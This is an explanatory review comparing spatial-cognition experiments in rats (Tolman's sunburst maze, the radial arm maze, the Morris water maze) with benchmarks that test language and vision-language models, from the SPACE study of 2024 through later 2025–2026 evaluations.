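# Whether language and vision-language models have spatial cognition, and how to test them against animals

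## Spatial cognition and the experiments used to detect it in animals

Spatial cognition is the capacity to perceive places and objects, remember where they are, transform them mentally, and use these abilities to navigate or handle objects. Humans, rats, bats, pigeons, dogs, elephants and many other animals have it. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for more than a century, often by putting rats in mazes. When an experimenter blocks the roundabout route a rat has learned to food, the rat will sometimes take a path it has never used that leads almost straight to the food. Can an artificial intelligence (AI) system do something comparable if it has learned about space only from written descriptions, photographs and recorded video?

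A language model (LLM) is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text across an enormous collection of documents, then to answer questions and carry out tasks, partly by reinforcing the answers that people prefer. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images or video as input. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Their training is disembodied, meaning that they learn from recordings without moving or acting in a space. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for spatial cognition in these models, described in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*

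A model without a body can take a maze test through a program that simulates the maze. The program first sends the model the view from the starting point, which may be a picture from within the maze, a small overhead map or a grid of text characters. The model replies with an action, such as a step forward or a left turn. The program works out where that action leads and sends back the new view, and this repeats until the model reaches the goal or the trial ends. The test's interface is everything between the model and the maze: the instructions, the format of the views, the memory and the list of permitted actions.

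Ramakrishnan and colleagues score tests of this kind using success weighted by path length (SPL). A trial scores 0 if the model never reaches the goal. Otherwise it scores L / max(P, L), where L is the length of the shortest possible route and P is the length of the route the model took. For example, a model that takes a 20-metre route when the shortest is 10 metres scores 0.5 on that trial. SPL is the average score over all trials.

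### Scales, viewpoints and maps

Researchers divide spatial cognition by scale. Large-scale tasks, such as getting back to a parked car after an hour in an unfamiliar town, involve moving through one's surroundings, so the viewer's perspective keeps changing while the places stay where they are. Small-scale tasks, such as working out which way to turn a jigsaw piece before picking it up, involve objects or layouts that one sees all at once. The viewer usually stays put and mentally turns or moves the object. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that scientists have demonstrated large-scale abilities in a wide range of animals but have studied small-scale abilities only in humans, typically with paper-and-pencil tests. Models can therefore be compared with animals mostly on large-scale tasks.

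An object's position can also be described in different ways. An egocentric description gives the position relative to the viewer, such as when the kettle is on the left, within arm's reach. This description becomes wrong as soon as the viewer turns round. An allocentric description, like a street map, does not depend on the viewer. It might place the kettle by the north wall, next to the sink.

An animal can solve many mazes with either kind of knowledge. *Rodent maze studies* (Wijnen, Genzel and van der Meij, 2024) explains how to distinguish the two with a plus-shaped maze. Suppose a rat always starts in the south arm and turns right to find food in the east arm. The experimenter then starts it in the north arm. A rat that has learned to turn right will now go west, while a rat that has learned where the food is will turn left and go east. Long practice on one task, or practice from only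 a few starting points, can shift a rat from the allocentric strategy towards the egocentric one.

Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. Someone who gets out of bed in the dark, takes three steps forward, turns right and takes four more can still point back to the bed, five steps away in a straight line, without seeing or touching anything. Path integration needs no landmarks, but each small misjudgement of a step or turn carries over into every later estimate, so the error tends to grow with the distance travelled.

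*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) defines a cognitive map as an internal representation of how places relate to one another that does not depend on the animal's current location and supports routes never travelled before. Suppose a person knows the way from home to the bakery and from home to the station, and one morning walks directly from the bakery to the station through streets she has never used. Her walk is a novel shortcut, which means a direct and previously untravelled route to a goal. Path integration alone would have given her the distance and direction to home, but to get from the bakery to the station she had to relate those two places to each other.

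### What the experimenter has to rule out

Rats can run a maze well without knowing its layout. Around 1900 the psychologist Willard Small built a rat-sized version of the maze at Hampton Court Palace in England, and noticed that two of his rats had gone blind but ran it as well as the others. John Watson then deprived rats of sight, smell, hearing or whiskers and found that they could still run the same maze. Wijnen and colleagues, who recount this history, point out that the maze had a single start and a single reward location. A rat could therefore get through it by remembering a sequence of body turns.

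Later experimenters learned to rule out such possibilities in advance. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019), which presents a simulated arena for giving animal-style tests to AI systems, sets out the rules that comparative psychologists follow. The animal must already have the basic functions the task assumes, such as moving about, recognising shapes and wanting the reward. Success must also require the ability under study. Finally, the experimenter must remove or control everything else that would let the animal succeed. The standard example is the smell of food in a maze. In a test of spatial ability, a non-spatial cue is anything that lets a subject answer correctly without that ability.

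### Latent learning

In the first half of the twentieth century, the prevailing account of animal learning did not include mental maps. Clark Hull at Yale explained learning through "habit strength", the strength of the bond between a stimulus and a response. According to the personal history *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, the aim was to predict the exact probability of each response on each trial. On this kind of view, a rat in a maze learns a chain of turns, which is strengthened by food at the end. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought that rats learned a map of their surroundings, and in 1948 he gathered the evidence in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*.

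One of the experiments Tolman relied on dates from 1930, when he and Charles Honzik trained three groups of hungry rats in a maze of T-shaped junctions. Each rat ran once a day. The first group found food in the goal box every day and got steadily better at reaching it. The second group never found any and improved only a little. The third group found nothing for ten days, then found food on day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the original data, shows that by day 12 the third group was doing as well as the first. *Tell me why*, a review of research on episodic memory, reports that the third group went on to reach the food even faster than the first.

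Rats in the third group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, and on day 12, their first chance to act on the discovery, they caught up with the first group. If rats needed food to learn a maze, the third group should have improved gradually from day 12, as the first group had from the start. The second group, which served as the control, had spent just as many days in the maze and showed no comparable jump. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had been learning the maze all along but had had no reason to show it, which is why psychologists call the effect latent learning.

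The experiment also clearly illustrates the difference between competence, what a subject is able to do, and performance, what it does in a particular test. Anyone who tested the third group on day 10 would have seen slow, wandering rats and might have concluded that they knew nothing about the maze.

Tolman could not tell from this result what form the rats' knowledge took, because a rat that had memorised the right series of turns during its unrewarded runs would have caught up just as fast. To find out, he needed a test in which memorised turns would not help.

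### The novel-shortcut test

Tolman published that test, known as the sunburst maze, with Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish in 1946, and Duvelle and Grieves have reconstructed its procedure in detail. Fifty-six female rats first learned a detour. Each crossed a central platform and followed a long, raised, S-shaped runway with right-angled bends to a box of food. A desk lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. Over the first days of training, the experimenters started each rat progressively farther back along the route, and by the day of the test every rat had run the full route five times.

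For the test, they removed the food box and blocked the old runway a short distance from the platform. They added 18 new paths radiating from the platform, one of which, path 6, led very close to where the food had been. Each rat had a single trial of up to six minutes, and a choice counted only if the rat ran to the end of a path (1.83 metres for a full-length one). Every rat first tried the blocked runway, and none made a choice before going round the edge of the platform at least once. The average choice took three and a half minutes.

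The experimenters left the six leftmost paths out of the scoring because they were shorter than the others and pointed away from the food. If a rat chose one of them, its next choice counted instead. Random choice among the remaining twelve paths would put about 8% of the 53 rats in the final count on each path, or four or five animals. Instead, 19 rats (36%) ran to the end of path 6. Path 1 was the next most popular, with 9 rats (17%), and the other paths each drew about as many as expected by chance.

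The design rules out the two simplest explanations for the rats' choice. They could not repeat their practised turns, because the runway was blocked, and they could not see or smell food at the old spot, because the food box had been removed. Removing the food also makes the test an early example of a probe trial, in which the experimenter takes away the reward or a cue to find out what the subject has learned. Tolman and his colleagues inferred that the rats on path 6 had learned where the food was, expected to find it there, and worked out that this path was the shortest way. In his 1948 article, Tolman took the result as evidence that rats acquire a broad map of their surroundings and not just a strip showing one route. Psychologists still dispute this interpretation, partly because few of the later repetitions gave the same result.

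### The radial arm maze

Thirty years later David Olton and Robert Samuelson designed a maze to test a different part of spatial cognition, the memory of where one has just been. Eight straight arms extend from a small central platform, and each has a bit of food at its far end, out of sight from the middle. The experimenter puts a hungry rat on the platform and lets it choose an arm. After each visit the rat returns to the centre and can choose any of the eight arms again. The food isn't replaced during a trial, so the most efficient strategy is to enter each arm exactly once, and every return to an emptied arm is an error.

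In the original 1976 experiment, about seven of a rat's first eight entries (87%) were into arms it had not yet visited. A rat choosing at random would visit 8 × (1 − (7/8)⁸), or about 5.3, different arms in eight entries. Yoerg and Kamil, using the same type of maze, report that rats often become almost error-free within 20 trials.

A rat could avoid revisiting arms by leaving a scent in each one and avoiding arms that carry it. *The sensory basis of spatial memory in the rat* (Zoladek and Roberts, 1978) summarises two tests of this possibility. Olton and Samuelson saturated the maze with a strong odour to mask any scent trail, and they rotated the maze in the middle of a trial. After the rotation, a visited arm could point in a direction the rat had not yet taken, and an unvisited arm could point in one it had. A rat guided by scent should avoid the visited arms, while a rat that remembers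 places should avoid the directions it has already taken. The rats kept choosing directions they had not yet taken, and the odour made no difference.

A rat could get a perfect score even more simply by always taking the next arm round. To control for this, Zoladek and Roberts fitted a transparent door to each arm. They first opened three doors one at a time, so that the rat had to visit three arms they had chosen, and then opened all eight. The three arms were either next to each other or separated by one or two arms. When there were gaps, a rat that simply went round in order would soon enter arms it had already emptied. The rats still averaged 7.7 to 7.9 different arms in eight choices, whatever the spacing.

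The two researchers then tested which senses the rats were using. They divided eight rats into four pairs: one blind, one without a sense of smell, one lacking both senses, and one intact. The pair that lacked only smell scored as well as before. White noise, which would have masked any sound the rats were using, had no effect. Only the two blind pairs got worse, dropping to between 6.4 and 6.8 different arms in the tests with forced choices. With only two rats per group, the exact sizes of these differences are not very reliable, but sighted rats beat blind ones in every version of the test.

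The next manipulation suggests how the blind rats were still doing better than chance. After the three forced visits, the experimenters turned the platform, with the rat on it, through three full circles one way and two and a half the other. Sighted rats were unaffected and scored 7.8. Blind rats fell to about 6, not far above the 5.4 that random choice would produce here. Their score fell about as much when the experimenters moved them to their home cages for a minute and put them back facing the opposite way. Across these two tests the blind rats made 82 errors, and in all but one of them the rat re-entered an arm it had visited before the disturbance rather than one it had visited since.

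These errors would be expected if the rats relied on path integration, because a rat that has been spun can no longer relate its position to where it was before the spin and has to start tracking its movements again. A habit of visiting the arms in order around the maze would produce a similar pattern of errors, so the pattern alone does not show that the rats used path integration. But such a habit would not explain why spinning the rats made them perform worse.

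### The Morris water maze

Food in a maze always has some smell, and arms and walls channel the animal's movements. Richard Morris, working at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, designed an apparatus that avoids both problems. *Morris water maze* (Morris, 2008) describes it as a round pool 1.5 to 2 metres across, filled with water at about 25°C that milk or latex has made opaque. The pool contains a platform 10 to 15 centimetres wide, with its top 1.5 centimetres below the surface. Rats swim well but want to get out, and the platform is their only way to do so. They cannot detect it from a distance, but they can see the room and the distinctive objects around the pool.

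The experimenter lowers the rat into the water at the edge, facing the wall, and changes the starting point from trial to trial so that no fixed series of movements leads to the platform. An overhead camera tracks the rat's path. Within a few trials, the swims get shorter and straighter.

*Spatial localization does not require the presence of local cues* (Morris, 1981), the first published experiment, included the essential control for cues coming from the platform itself. It compared four groups of rats. Two groups could see the platform, which stood just above the surface of the water, while for the other two it was hidden just below. Within each pair, the platform stayed in the same position for one group and moved around for the other. Every group learned rapidly except the one whose platform was both hidden and moving. If the rats had been detecting a faint cue from the platform, such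 as a smell or a ripple, this group should have learned too. Its failure means that the rats with a hidden but fixed platform were relying on the platform's location in the room.

A rat can learn to escape faster without remembering where the platform is. It might discover that the platform is always a certain distance from the wall and swim in circles at that distance until it bumps into it. The probe trial tests for this. After training, the experimenter removes the platform and lets the rat swim for 60 seconds. A rat that circles or swims at random will spend about 15 seconds in each quarter of the pool. Rapp, Rosenberg and Gallagher describe trained rats as consistently spending the most time in the quarter that used to hold the platform. These rats swim back and forth over the exact spot before they begin to look elsewhere. Morris mentions reports that blind rats do surprisingly well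 in the water maze except on probe trials, which is a good reason to include these trials.

When a drug or an injury makes rats worse at the task, the cause may not be poor memory, so experimenters also run trials with a visible platform. A rat that fails these too has a problem with its eyes, muscles or motivation, and its failure to find the hidden platform is weak evidence about its memory. Morris considers this check only a first pass and is unsure how sensitive it is.

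A later version tests how quickly a rat can learn a location. Experimenters move the platform to a new position each day, so the rat has to search for it on the first swim, which usually takes about a minute. On the second swim the rat generally reaches the platform much faster, having learned the new location from a single visit.

### Place cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain with a central role in memory, in freely moving rats. They reported that some nerve cells, now called place cells, fired according to where the rat was. In *Lost in Space*, the neuroscientist Barnes describes each place cell as firing only when the rat is in one particular location, so that the combined activity of many such cells forms a record of the environment as the animal moves through a maze. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel built on the finding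 in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, which argued that Tolman's map physically exists in the brain and is located in the hippocampus.

Morris designed the water maze to show what the newly discovered cells were for, and his group soon found that rats with damage to the hippocampus do badly on probe trials. After many trials over many days, such rats can still learn to search quite close to the location of a platform that never moves. But when the platform moves every day, rats that have lost the whole hippocampus never learn its new location from one visit, however long they train.

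## The view that current models lack spatial cognition

Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Apple adapted experiments like Tolman's for the leading models of 2024. Their paper opens by answering the question in its title with "Not yet." Models that did very well in mathematics and programming scored close to chance when they had to work out where things were in a building from a video tour. The paper, which appeared in October 2024 and was presented the following year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, framed the later debate.

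"Not yet" is a claim about the models of one year, and it doesn't rule out that a later model trained in the same disembodied way could do better.

### A forerunner in words

A year earlier, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, looked for cognitive maps using only text. One of their prompts describes a lobby and six rooms. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, where a chest holds 50 dollars. The model has to choose which room to enter from the lobby to make the most money. The researchers then changed the setup, for example by switching the doors so that room 3 led to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, or by adding a door from the lobby to a new room 7 that opened straight onto room 6. They put questions like these to eight LLMs, using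 six networks of rooms.

OpenAI's GPT-4 was among the strongest. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It did especially badly on networks made of tightly linked clusters. When the goal lay one cluster away, GPT-4 found the shortest route in none of 30 attempts at its most predictable setting, and in at most 10% with more randomness allowed. It invented doors, took detours or went in circles. The models did well, however, when asked only to list which rooms connected to which. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models were reusing routes already spelled out in the prompt, and could not assemble single connections into a map.

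The study's results on questions with a new door complicate that conclusion. GPT-4 averaged 0.56 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 averaged 0.52, but both scored a perfect 1.00 when the researchers added an instruction to reason step by step. At least on this kind of question, the models were capable of more than they showed without that instruction.

CogEval also tests only part of what a cognitive map does. Its rooms have no size and its doors have no direction, so no question depends on distance or angle. CogEval also uses the same networks with the rooms replaced by people who know each other. The prompt states where the new door leads, whereas Tolman's rats had to work out which of 18 unfamiliar paths pointed toward the food.

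### How SPACE works

The Apple team's benchmark, SPACE, restores distances, angles and viewpoints. It has 15 tasks, five large-scale and ten small-scale. For the large-scale tasks, the team took ten floor plans from earlier research, including Tolman's, and built each one as three simulated interiors with different wall textures, for a total of 30 environments. Paintings of everyday objects hang on the walls as landmarks.

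The model first receives a walkthrough of an environment from a starting point to a goal, as a series of images or text grids. Three of the five tasks that follow are multiple-choice questions with four options:

- **Direction.** The model has to imagine facing one painting, say the shopping cart, and choose the angle at which it would find another, say the lawn mower.
- **Distance.** It chooses the correct list of straight-line distances from one landmark to the others. The team made the wrong lists fairly easy to reject by getting the proportions wrong as well as the lengths.
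- **Map sketching.** It picks the correct map out of four. It does not have to draw anything.

In the other two tasks the model has to move. For route retracing, the walkthrough shows the shortest way to the goal, and the model has to repeat it. For shortcut discovery, the walkthrough takes detours, and the model has to reach the goal by a more direct route it has never observed. With first-person views, the model moves a quarter of a metre or turns 30 degrees at a time, and has to declare when it has arrived. If it stops in the wrong place, the trial ends in failure.

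The team presented all this in three formats. The first uses images from the model's point of view. The second is a coloured overhead map of only the 2.5 × 2.5 metres around the model, so the model still has to join many small pieces together. The third turns that map into a 5 × 5 grid of characters, in which 0 is an obstacle, 1 is open floor, a letter is a landmark and an asterisk is the model's position. The two overhead formats remove the need to interpret perspective, and the third lets language models without vision take the test.

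Both navigation tasks use SPL, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues report as a percentage. In the shortcut task, a model that ignored the instruction and copied the walkthrough, including its detours, would still reach the goal and get partial credit. If the walkthrough were twice as long as necessary, copying it would score 50. A very low score therefore means that the model usually failed to reach the goal by any route.

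### Near chance in first person

The table gives the scores that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model with the best average in the first-person format. The first three rows are percentages of correct answers and the last two are SPL. The human scores are for the first-person format.

| Task | Chance | People | GPT-4o, first-person images | GPT-4o, map images | GPT-4o, text grid |
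|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 25 | 82.8 | 32.0 | 29.5 | 28.7 |
| Distance | 25 | 83.2 | 36.5 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| Map sketching | 25 | 96.6 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Route retracing | 0 | not tested | 6.6 | 23.6 | 27.5 |
| Shortcut discovery | 0 | not tested | 6.4 | 25.9 | 26.6 |

A model that took the perfect route in about two of the 30 environments and failed in the rest would get an SPL of 6.4. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other leading model in the study, scored 7.4 for retracing and 0.0 for shortcuts in the first-person format.

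Some of GPT-4o's multiple-choice scores are a little above chance. The distance score is based on 135 questions and probably reflects some information about the layout. The map score is based on only 30, so one question changes it by more than three percentage points. But people answered more than 80% of the same questions correctly after watching one video, and no model came close to that with images.

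GPT-4o's navigation scores roughly quadrupled when an overhead map replaced the first-person view, so interpreting the camera view must have been a large part of its difficulty with navigation. Its direction score did not improve at all. The overhead formats showed the walls and landmarks on a grid, but the model still could not identify which way one landmark lay from another. This failure is better evidence for the "not yet" view than the first-person scores are, because poor visual perception does not explain it.

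The narrowest gap between models and people is also in an overhead format. With text grids, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right map 51.7% of the time. People, who find long sequences of character grids hard to take in, did so 66.7% of the time.

GPT-4o mostly failed to retrace a route it had just been shown, a task that does not require a map. Tolman's rats, by contrast, had already run the full practised route five times before their shortcut test. A model that cannot repeat a known route will also fail to find a new one, whether or not it has a map, so the shortcut scores on their own are weak evidence about maps. The direction and map questions are better evidence because they involve no steering.

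### The small-scale tasks

Psychologists designed the ten small-scale tasks for people, and most began as pencil-and-paper or tabletop tests. Three require the subject to imagine moving shapes or itself. In mental rotation, the subject sees a solid shape and picks out the same shape from another angle. In the Minnesota Paper Form Board test, the subject works out how the cut-up pieces of a square fit together. In perspective taking, the subject looks at several objects, imagines standing at one and facing a second, and gives the angle to a third. When the tasks were presented as images, no model scored above 36% on any of these three, while people scored 78.5% to 84%.

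Two more tests concern simple perception. In the water-level test, which Jean Piaget devised for children, the subject sees a partly filled container and chooses how the water will lie when the container is tilted. GPT-4o got 59.0% right and people got 94.0%. In the line-orientation test, the subject matches the angle between two lines to a set of reference lines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among the models with 40.5%, less than half the human score.

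The models did much better on the four tasks that test attention and short-term memory. In the selective-attention task, the subject finds every copy of a target in a grid of similar items. Four models scored above 95% on the text version, where people scored 96%. In the Corsi task, which clinicians use with patients who may have brain damage, the subject reproduces the order in which someone tapped a set of blocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.5% on it in text but only 56.5% with images. When the task was to add two grids of dots under a few simple rules, its score fell from 91.5% in text to 48.0% with images. In the fourth task, the subject searches for treasures hidden in boxes one after another. The boxes' labels change after every choice, so the subject has to remember the boxes by position.

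The last task shows the model a whole maze from above, so the model doesn't need to remember earlier views or understand perspective. It has up to 250 moves to reach the exit. GPT-4o solved 10.4% of the mazes presented as images and 21.5% of those presented as text, the best result in each format.

The highest average scores on the small-scale tasks were 43.8% with images (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 65.2% with text (GPT-4o), where chance is about 23%. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the water-level test has no text version and several other tests are much easier in text. In the text version of mental rotation, for instance, the model only has to recognize a grid of numbers turned on its side. But the team considers the text and image versions of the Corsi and dot-adding tasks closely matched. If a model can remember a sequence of positions presented as text but not as images,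 the problem is more likely in how it processes images than in its memory.

Perspective taking is another exception to the general pattern of failure. On the text version, GPT-4v, an older OpenAI model, scored 67.5%, compared with 75.0% for people. Every object in a text grid has a row and a column, so a model can calculate the angle with school trigonometry. It is debatable whether that counts as imagining another viewpoint.

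### Did the models understand what they received?

A model might fail a spatial task because it cannot read the input, just as a rat that cannot see the landmarks will fail a landmark test however good its memory is. To check for this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote simpler questions about the same images and grids and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4v. They argue that if a model can answer these questions, it can read the input, so its failure on the main tasks is a failure of spatial cognition.

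The clearest result comes from perspective taking. GPT-4o counted and named the scattered objects in the pictures correctly 99.6% of the time, and judged whether one was to the left of another with 89.8% accuracy. But on the perspective-taking task, which used the same pictures, it scored 26.5%, about the same as guessing. The text grids gave a similar result. GPT-4o averaged 90.9% on questions about a single grid, such as which cells are open and where the landmarks are, but only 28.7% on the direction questions, which require joining dozens of grids together.

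The control is much weaker for first-person images, the format closest to an animal's experience. GPT-4o always named the painting in view and could usually tell which side of the image it was on. But when shown two consecutive frames and asked whether the camera had moved forward, turned left, turned right or stayed still, GPT-4o was right only 59.3% of the time and GPT-4v 48.0%. A walkthrough contains between 61 and 240 frames. At 59.3% accuracy per step, with independent errors, the chance of judging ten steps in a row correctly is about 0.5%. A model that misjudges movement this often would build the wrong map even if it were excellent at building maps.

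The team dropped every second frame from the walkthroughs in the main test because the companies' software did not accept as many images as the longest walkthroughs contained. This made the walkthroughs even harder to follow.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge the poor result on camera movement but still conclude that the models' failures most likely come from a lack of spatial cognition. Sensing one's own movement is arguably part of spatial cognition, since path integration depends on it, but if so, the question about camera movement cannot also serve as a check that the models understood the input. The first-person scores show that the models could not do the task as a whole, but not which part of it caused the failure.

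Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best average on two of the five sets of tasks, did not take the comprehension tests at all.

The interface may also have lowered the models' scores. The models could reason at length about the walkthrough before navigating, but the instructions then limited them to one or two short sentences of reasoning per step. The CogEval result for step-by-step reasoning suggests that such limits can matter a good deal. The printed instructions for the overhead formats are also inconsistent, because they require the model to end by choosing "stop" but list only up, down, left and right as permitted answers. It is unknown how many trials this spoiled, if any. The inconsistency cannot explain the lower first-person scores, because the instructions for that format list the actions correctly.

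### The comparison with animals

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models "fall short of the spatial intelligence of animals" and perform near chance on a number of classic tests of animal cognition. The comparison with animals is the paper's most striking claim and the one with the least direct support. No animal took any of the tests, and the paper does not compare the models' scores with results from published animal experiments.

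Most of the 15 tasks have no animal version. The ten small-scale tests are human tests. The direction and distance questions come from studies of people and begin by asking the subject to imagine standing somewhere, an instruction that can't be given to a rat. A rat also can't choose among four sketched maps. The remaining two tasks, route retracing and shortcut discovery, most resemble animal experiments, but the paper has neither animal nor human scores for them. Its human baseline came from 29 adults who worked through files on their own computers, which was practical only for multiple-choice questions. On these two tasks, readers can therefore compare the models only with a program that moves at random and with a perfect score.

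Neither comparison shows how a rat would do. In the sunburst experiment, only 36% of the rats ran to the end of the path that led closest to the food, and Tolman still took the result as evidence of a map. The rats had also walked the training route themselves, with food at the end, while GPT-4o received a single recording. No conversion exists between the two measures, so GPT-4o's shortcut score of 25.9 with map images might be better or worse than a rat's.

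The claim is probably right about simple route-following in the models of 2024. Rats learn to retrace a path to food in almost any maze, and a score of 6.6 on a route the model has just watched is very poor. But this compares experiments that differ in training, senses, motivation and scoring. A fair test would give the models a procedure that has also been used with animals, and score both the same way.

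### Reruns on newer models

SPACE does not appear to have been rerun on any model from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?*, a 2025 survey and benchmark that describes SPACE's retracing, shortcut and map tasks. It reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from nearly 20 existing benchmarks, but gives no separate scores for those three tasks. Newer models also still score below people on some other spatial tests. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% and people scored 87.8%. The 2024 scores don't show whether GPT-5.4 could retrace a route through one of the Apple team's buildings.

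## The view that spatial ability is emerging in current models

Models newer than those tested in SPACE have taken many other spatial tests, and their scores have risen quickly. By the autumn of 2026, the best models matched or nearly matched people on some tests where the leading models of 2025 had scored little better than chance. These gains make the failures of 2024 look temporary. The best evidence comes from tests in which the model receives all its material at the start, such as a set of photographs, and then answers a question or draws something.

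### GPT-5 in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, put it and its main competitors through eight existing benchmarks, with about 24,000 questions on images and videos. They sorted the questions into six abilities:

- **Metric measurement:** estimating sizes and distances from a picture.
- **Spatial relations:** telling how the objects in one view lie relative to each other.
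- **Mental reconstruction:** working out an object's full shape from a few views of it.
- **Perspective taking:** relating what one sees from different viewpoints.
- **Deformation and assembly:** folding, knotting and fitting parts together.
- **Comprehensive reasoning:** combining the other abilities over many steps, with a good deal to remember.

The team adjusted the scores for guessing, so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 100. On four-option questions, 25% correct becomes 0 and 62.5% becomes 50. GPT-5 averaged 43.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 40.3 but only about half the human average of 86.4.

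The average combines very uneven results. GPT-5 was about as good as people at estimating sizes and judging relations within a single view. But on MMSI, a benchmark whose questions require information from several images, it scored 20.1 and people scored 96.3. In perspective taking, it trailed people by as much as 80 points. On two mental-reconstruction tasks, including one on rotating solid shapes, it did worse than random guessing. In one example that Cai and colleagues examined closely, the model tried to match objects across photographs but misjudged how the camera had turned. GPT-4o had the same trouble with consecutive frames in SPACE.

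In 2025, models could handle a single view fairly well but mostly could not combine several views. The case for emergence depends on whether later models learned to do so.

### GPT-6 Astra a year later

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested six frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on 55 benchmarks. On two-dimensional spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 and people scored 95.8. On three-dimensional and multiview reasoning, it scored 89.6 and people scored 94.1. The other five models scored between 66.8 and 77.2 on the multiview questions, so near-human performance on them was not yet typical of frontier models in September 2026.

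The human figures come from the papers that introduced each benchmark. Different people took those tests under different conditions, so a lead of 0.2 points is effectively a tie. Rasheed and colleagues used MMSI and two other multiview-heavy benchmarks from the 2025 study, on which GPT-5 had trailed people by 33 to 55 percentage points. They report only averages for groups of benchmarks, so the change on each one is unknown. But if those three make up much of the multiview group, most of the gap closed in thirteen months.

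GPT-6 Astra is still poor at exact geometry. When it reconstructs a scene from several photographs, its error is about 2.3 times that of a program built for the task. This is a limitation for engineering, but it is weak evidence of how the model compares with people or animals, because Rasheed and colleagues have no human score for the task and rats can find their way home without centimetre accuracy.

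Models have also improved at assembly, another of GPT-5's weak points. The research group Epoch AI tests whether a model can identify the assembly mistake in a photograph of a piece of IKEA furniture. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best model got 28% right in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra got about 80%.

Gallagher (2026), who has a background in architecture, made a less formal comparison in *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*. He asked 13 models to turn sketches of a simple house into construction drawings. He found the drawings from the strongest models of spring 2026 crude and cartoonish. By October he thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with skilled guidance, could produce drawings good enough for a building permit. This is one person's judgement, and the guidance came from someone who knew what the drawings should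 look like.

### Tracking positions in text

Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* tests models using only text. The model reads a description of a square board with numbered tiles and a few particles, each facing a certain direction. It then reads a list of 10 to 200 actions. Particles step and turn, and sometimes the whole board moves or turns, carrying the particles with it. The model must then give a particle's absolute position or direction (an allocentric question) or its position or direction relative to something else (an egocentric question). In the published example, a particle steps backward while still facing south. The board then turns 180 degrees, so the particle ends up facing north.

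OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from the spring of 2025, got 14.55% of the 330 problems right. GPT-5 got 73.94%, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, got 99%. A model that made a mistake on one action in a hundred would complete 200 actions without a mistake only about 13% of the time, so GPT-5.4 must be making very few. Snorkel AI has since archived the benchmark.

The task resembles path integration, except that an animal has to sense its own movements, while the text here gives every movement exactly. A short computer program could get a perfect score. GPT-5.4's result is good evidence that a language model can keep an accurate record of positions and headings over a long sequence, but it doesn't show that the model could extract those movements from a video. The same model fell well short of people on the spatial test *Show, Don't Tell*.

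Some of the low scores on SnorkelSpatial also look suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came second to GPT-5 in Cai and colleagues' ranking, got 15.15%, about the same as much weaker models. OpenAI's o4-mini did far worse than the older o3-mini. Snorkel AI counts an answer as wrong if the model fails to produce the required format in ten attempts, and some models may have failed for that reason. If so, part of the rise in scores since 2025 reflects models getting better at producing the required format.

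### Drawing a floor plan from photographs

In *Blueprint-Bench*, Petersson, Backlund and colleagues (2025) gave models about 20 ordinary interior photographs of each of 50 apartments and asked for a floor plan. This task is harder to dismiss as bookkeeping, because the model has to work out the layout from the photographs. The plans must use black lines for walls, green lines for doors and a red dot in each room so that a program can read them.

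In September 2025, most models asked to draw floor plans from photographs did no better than a baseline of typical floor plans that models had drawn without seeing any photographs. GPT-5 and three others beat the baseline, but people still did much better. Letting models work as agents, which can open files and revise their work, hardly helped. The GPT-5 agent looked through the photographs, wrote a program to draw a plan and submitted the plan without looking at it.

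Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, tests only agents. Each agent works through the 50 apartments in order and can record strategies and common layouts in a notepad for use on later apartments.

The scoring program reduces each plan to a network of rooms joined by doors and compares it with the real apartment's network. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect. The program divides the number of connections the two plans share by the number that appear in either plan. If the real apartment has five connections and the model draws five, four of them correctly, the plans share four out of six, for a score of 0.67 on this part. Another 20% depends on how many doors each room has, 10% on the fraction of possible connections that exist, 10% on the number of rooms, 5% on the number of doors and 5% on door orientation. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that the baseline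 without photographs scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. Epoch AI's description of the test, *Blueprint-Bench 2*, adds that no AI model judges the plans and that the same plan always gets the same score.

The table gives scores for some of the models on Andon Labs' leaderboard, in order of release.

| Model | Released (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 0.265 |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.271 |
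| Claude Fable 5 | June | 0.386 |
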